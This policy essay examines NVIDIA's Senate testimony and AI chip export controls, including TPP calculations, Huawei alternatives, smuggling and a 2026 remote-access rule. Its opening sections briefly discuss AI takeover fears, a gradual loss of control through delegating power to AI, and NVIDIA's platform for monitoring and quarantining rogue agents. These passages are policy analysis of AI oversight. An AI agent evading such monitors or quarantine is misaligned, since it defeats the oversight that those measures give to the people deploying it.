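Dally was right that people decide whether to connect an AI to a car, a bank account or a power grid, but no single group decides for everyone. Software is easy to copy and many models are open source, as he pointed out, so anyone with a copy of a model can decide what to connect it to, however careful its developer was. Outsiders had already used AutoGPT to turn a chatbot into an agent.

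Competition makes careful decisions harder. A company that checks every output works more slowly than a rival that checks a few. It may stop checking small tasks, then larger ones, without ever deciding to put an AI in charge of the business. At the July hearing, Blumenthal compared the AI industry to a gold rush and warned that economic pressure leads companies to cut corners.

In all the uses Dally described for medicine, teaching and auditing, AI assists a professional, and he wrote that it would never replace a doctor or nurse. He recommended a human in the loop for critical uses but did not ask Congress to require one. His claim that AI will never "seize" power also leaves out a slower way of losing control, in which people give power to AI and later find it hard to take back.

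### Huang and NVIDIA's platform for rogue agents

On the London panel, Dally still described AI as something that would assist people in their professions and daily lives. Huang has been the more prominent critic of fears about AI. TechRadar noted that he did not sign a 2023 open letter that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. In December 2025, he called an AI takeover "extremely unlikely" and said that new computing power was going into accuracy and control (Ticong, 2025, *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan*).

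Soon afterwards Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, complained that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "science fiction narrative", though he conceded that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of…*. In July 2026 he told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", urged policymakers not to act on "science fiction", and said that frightening people away from using AI was the greater danger.

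Dally at least gave reasons that a critic could test. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, thought Huang would be more credible if he explained why people should be less afraid, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Gordon believed Huang's optimism was genuine but saw an obvious commercial interest. Huang had told a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September that the cybersecurity industry was talking up threats because it had products to launch. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. That week, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and warned that AI could soon destroy humanity.

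Eighteen days later NVIDIA launched its own security product, the Open Agent Safety Platform. It combines hardware and software and involves more than 100 industry partners, according to Uko (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents*. Nashrulla (2026) reports in *Nvidia unveils tools to keep rogue AI agents in check* that NVIDIA said the platform could monitor agents' behaviour and quarantine suspicious ones. Huang's remark about creating demand could apply to this launch too, but the disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that the problem is real.

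Uko reported that the platform can quarantine an agent in milliseconds. No person can approve or refuse an action that quickly, so the quarantine resembles Smith's safety brake more than Dally's human in the loop, except that software decides when to apply it. On 2 December Huang urged developers to give agents the minimum permissions they need, monitor them continuously and test them against attack in simulated environments, according to EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Calls for Stronger AI-Agent Safeguards at GTC Washington, D.C*. Dally had presented limited connections as a fact about AI, whereas Huang was asking developers to impose them.

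## Whether chips are a chokepoint

Near the end of his opening remarks, Dally said that "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a chokepoint to AI development". He accepted that American computing platforms might be the most efficient and the easiest to use, but said that developers abroad had other viable choices and that other countries were building AI systems "with or without U.S. components". He concluded that safe AI would need international cooperation. In his written statement, he called for "every major power" to take part, which would include China, but he left out that phrase at the hearing.

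Dally's claim that chips are not a chokepoint suited NVIDIA. If they are one, a government that wants to slow AI development abroad will start by restricting NVIDIA's sales. The company's finance chief said in August 2023 that China had historically provided 20% to 25% of its data centre revenue. Smith told Hawley that China accounted for 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue, so strict export controls would cost Microsoft much less.

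### The controls of October 2022

The United States already restricted exports of AI chips to China when Dally testified. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring export licences for chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Training a large model takes both, because thousands of chips have to share their results. The rules covered NVIDIA's A100 and its successor, the H100. They also restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips, which made it harder for China to produce its own. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that calculated about as fast but had slower connections.

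Blumenthal called these controls "a first step", and the framework asked for more.

### The exchange on exports

Late in the hearing, Blumenthal asked Smith whether Microsoft could prevent misuse of its technology in China. Smith defended the company's record and then proposed combining export controls on chips, cloud services and AI models. He gave the hypothetical example of a country other than China about which Washington had "some qualms". NVIDIA could send chips there only to the data centre of a trusted, licensed company, which would have to run the model securely, know its customers and block certain uses.

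The idea for customer checks came from banking. Smith had told Blackburn that banks had worked under "Know Your Customer" rules since the 1990s, and that similar rules would help a cloud provider find out who was abusing its service. He later said the banking rules were imperfect but had done a lot of good against terrorist and criminal money.

Blumenthal compared AI hardware with nuclear technology. He said the United States cooperates with adversaries on nuclear safety but still stops American companies from helping the Chinese and Russian nuclear programmes, partly by limiting sales of "chokepoint technologies" for enrichment. He asked where to draw the line on AI hardware, and added that Dally had said the technology spreads easily. Dally had been talking about model weights, which fit on a USB drive, whereas chips are physical goods made in a small number of factories.

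Dally did not correct him on that, but he rejected the comparison. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said "there really isn't a chokepoint", because other companies in America, Asia and Europe also made chips that could do AI. "I wish we were" the only ones, he said. He said buyers who could not get American chips would get others. He then argued that a chip's usefulness depends more on software than on the chip itself. If the standard AI chip came from another country, programmers everywhere would start writing for it, it would become dominant, and leadership would pass to that country. He used Singapore as his example, though the controls under discussion were aimed at China. He asked the senators to balance national security and the risk of abuse against keeping the American lead.

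Smith called this an important point but did not accept that a sale is justified because somebody else would make it. He said that refusing to help people abuse others' rights was "the best reason in the world to lose some business", and that he did not want to look back in retirement on something bad Microsoft had done because another company would have done it anyway.

Hartzog agreed, and said that if a technology is that dangerous, lawmakers should ask again whether it ought to exist. He said America should not want to win a "race to violate human rights". Blumenthal said that a country that thinks only of its economic or political interests loses its way. He also saw a gap in the controls. Most AI companies rent their computing power, so a foreign customer could use restricted chips without importing any. He said a company leasing out a supercomputer needs to be sure that its customer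 is not the Chinese army.

These replies don't refute Dally's prediction. A government that NVIDIA refused to supply might continue its surveillance with another company's chips, but Smith's point was that NVIDIA would then have no part in it. Dally seemed to accept this principle. He had told Blackburn that NVIDIA tried not to sell to people who would use its technology to "suppress others", a policy that makes sense even if those people can buy chips elsewhere. But the principle works best when the seller knows who will use the chips. It gives little guidance on selling to an ordinary cloud company that may rent them to anyone, which is why Smith's customer checks mattered.

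### Strong and weak chokepoints

Whether Dally was right depends on how much control an input must give to count as a chokepoint. A strong chokepoint has no substitute, so a buyer who cannot get it has to stop. If substitutes exist but cost more, perform worse or take years to develop, the chokepoint is weak. Dally's evidence counts only against chips being a strong chokepoint. He came close to conceding that they are a weak one when he allowed that American platforms might be the most efficient and the easiest to use.

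A weak chokepoint can be enough for export controls, because they usually aim to delay a rival and raise its costs. The same is true of the nuclear controls that Dally wanted to distinguish from chip controls. Nuclear controls did not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006, but few people would conclude that enrichment equipment should be sold freely.

Dally's claim covers both companies and nations, and he was largely right about companies. In 2022 Google trained PaLM, a language model three times the size of GPT-3, on 6,144 chips of its own design, and it has since trained its Gemini models on its own chips too. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that NVIDIA provided over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, a dominant share but not a monopoly, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. These alternatives do little to support his claim about nations,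 however, because Google and Amazon are American and the US government can restrict their chips as well.

### CUDA and the cost of switching

Dally's software argument is his best one, but it also weakens his case. NVIDIA could lose its 4 million developers and 300 libraries of code if foreign buyers moved to another chip. Those developers and libraries also keep buyers from moving quickly, because a company that changes chips has to rewrite and retest its programs and retrain its staff. If switching were easy, CUDA would give NVIDIA little lasting advantage, and America would have less to lose.

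The two halves are consistent if the effects of controls change over time. At first, buyers have to use worse tools. Later, they have tools of their own, and NVIDIA may have lost their business permanently. The disagreement is then about how long this takes and whether the delay is worth the loss.

Dally's account of NVIDIA's history suggests that winning developers over to a new chip platform takes a long time. The company released CUDA in 2006, won over researchers "one developer at a time" and waited six years for AlexNet. He wrote that the research after AlexNet was "largely performed on our GPU-powered platforms". He also credited those platforms with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and with the work that led to ChatGPT. That history is an odd background for the claim that no company controls a chokepoint, since in his telling every major step ran on one company's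 products, although it does not prove that nobody could have done the work on other chips. A follower should need less time than NVIDIA did, because it can copy what worked and because common programming tools such as PyTorch hide many of the differences between chips.

### Taiwan and Hawley's written questions

Hawley sent Dally three questions after the hearing, and Dally answered each in one sentence. Hawley asked how an invasion of Taiwan would affect NVIDIA's supply of semiconductors. Dally answered that if its suppliers there were disrupted, the company would have to look for other sources of many parts and services. He did not say whether such sources existed or how long the search would take. Hawley also asked how the United States could secure its access to semiconductors, and Dally recommended continued access to factories around the world, "including Taiwan, Korea, and the United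 States". His third answer called for open markets abroad, which amounts to an argument against broad export controls.

The question about Taiwan exposed the weakest part of his claim. NVIDIA designs its chips but does not make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC made both the A100 and the H100. In a 2021 study, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips. Most of the chip designers Dally could list, across three continents, would have to rely on TSMC. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the chips also need specialised high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply too.

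No single nation owns this whole chain, so Dally was right in a literal sense. But the United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, and in 2020 it used that authority to stop TSMC from making chips for China's Huawei. Controls therefore need the cooperation of only a few governments, including those of Taiwan and the Netherlands, rather than that of "every major power".

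### Export rules from 2023 to 2026

Five weeks after the hearing, in October 2023, the Biden administration tightened its controls. It dropped the test of connection speed that had let NVIDIA sell the A800 and H800, and relied mainly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the A100 it comes to

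312 × 16 = 4,992,

just over the new limit of 4,800. NVIDIA then designed a slower chip for China, the H20.

In January 2025, the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It had halted AI chip exports to China in April, but in July it told NVIDIA that shipments of the H20 could resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). By then China's government was discouraging companies from buying the chip. In October 2025, Huang said that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

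That fall complicates NVIDIA's case for selling, which implies that Chinese programmers pushed towards other chips by American refusals to sell would return if sales were allowed. Beijing wants its own chip industry and may keep building one whatever Washington allows.

In December 2025 Trump said NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government. The H200 has more than six times the peak speed of the H20. A rule in January 2026 let officials review H200 export applications case by case, according to ABC News. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper generation to China in its third quarter. It then stopped shipping them and left them out of its forecast, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported.

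### Chinese chips and smuggled ones

China has substitutes, and Huawei makes the best known. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system calculated about 1.7 times as fast as a leading NVIDIA system. But it needed 384 chips to NVIDIA's 72 and about four times the power. Each Huawei chip was therefore less than a third as fast as an NVIDIA chip, and the system used about 2.4 times as much electricity for the same work. A country with plenty of electricity can accept that inefficiency if it can make enough chips. An American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

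Huawei has also shown that its chips can train a large model. Its researchers reported in *Pangu Ultra* (2025) that they had trained a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 8,192 of the company's processors. The usual estimate is six operations for each parameter and token, which gives

6 × 135 × 10⁹ × 13.2 × 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is about 34 times the compute behind GPT-3, and it disproves the idea of a strong chokepoint at the level of 2023's models.

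Other Chinese developers have stayed with NVIDIA when they could. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train a successor on Huawei's chips, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to NVIDIA's for training, but kept Huawei's for running the model. In this case chips were a weak chokepoint, and the difficulty seems to have involved software as well as speed.

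Smuggling also suggests that Dally overrated the alternatives, since buyers with equally good chips at home would have little reason to pay smugglers. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the firm's estimate that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. If each chip takes 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. The figure is rough and may cover several years, but it is five times Kessler's ceiling for Huawei's output in 2025, and leakage on this scale is a serious failure of the controls.

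Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, sides with Dally. He suggests that the controls may be giving Huawei, Cambricon and others a protected market, which subsidies never could, and that NVIDIA's strongest advantage could suffer first. A protected market does help a young industry, and Dally was right to warn about it. But customers alone do not give Huawei access to TSMC's factories or ASML's best machines.

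### The rules in December 2026

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of the gap Blumenthal had described. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from renting chips in third countries to get round the limits on shipments.

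"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or a linked group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In A100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 2,400 chips.

At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could repeat GPT-3's training in about 12 days. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill. So under the rule, Chinese companies can rent enough chips to train modest models, but it would be very hard for them to train the largest ones that way. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

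The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tells data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers and who owns them. It also makes it harder for chip designers in countries subject to the licence requirement to have advanced chips made at outside factories. Those countries now include Singapore, which Dally gave as an example of a country that might take over the lead.

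Three years later, much of Smith's plan has become law, with the exception of models. The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights, so the US government controls chips and chip rentals but has dropped that control on the models trained on them.

The early effects are mixed. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It thought Chinese laboratories might train models in China and run them abroad, which would increase demand for Chinese training chips, consistent with Dally's argument.

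### NVIDIA's present argument

On 3 December 2026 Huang testified on export controls before the Senate Banking Committee. Its chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang agreed that smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China. He said he believed that NVIDIA had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, which doesn't rule out sales to customers it didn't suspect. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or NVIDIA (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

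Huang thought the problem arose after NVIDIA had sold its chips to computer makers. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said their users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem. Dally's assurance to Blackburn had concerned the people NVIDIA sells to, so it did not cover these users. Three days before the hearing, NVIDIA had announced that it would make cloud companies use a tool to verify who and where their users are (Stepansky, 2026, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*). Huang also described Fleet Intelligence, software that helps locate chips, but warned that some customers and countries might refuse it.

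In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) kept the core of Dally's case for exports, arguing that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. But he added that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. That priority depends on Washington and NVIDIA being able to decide who gets the best chips and when, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody controls a chokepoint.

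Huang told Senator Katie Britt that American companies should be free to sell older generations of chips abroad where the government permits it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable". Selling older chips could work only if they were good enough to keep Chinese programmers using CUDA but slow enough to keep Chinese developers behind. As Huawei's chips improve, that becomes harder, because NVIDIA would have to offer faster chips to compete.
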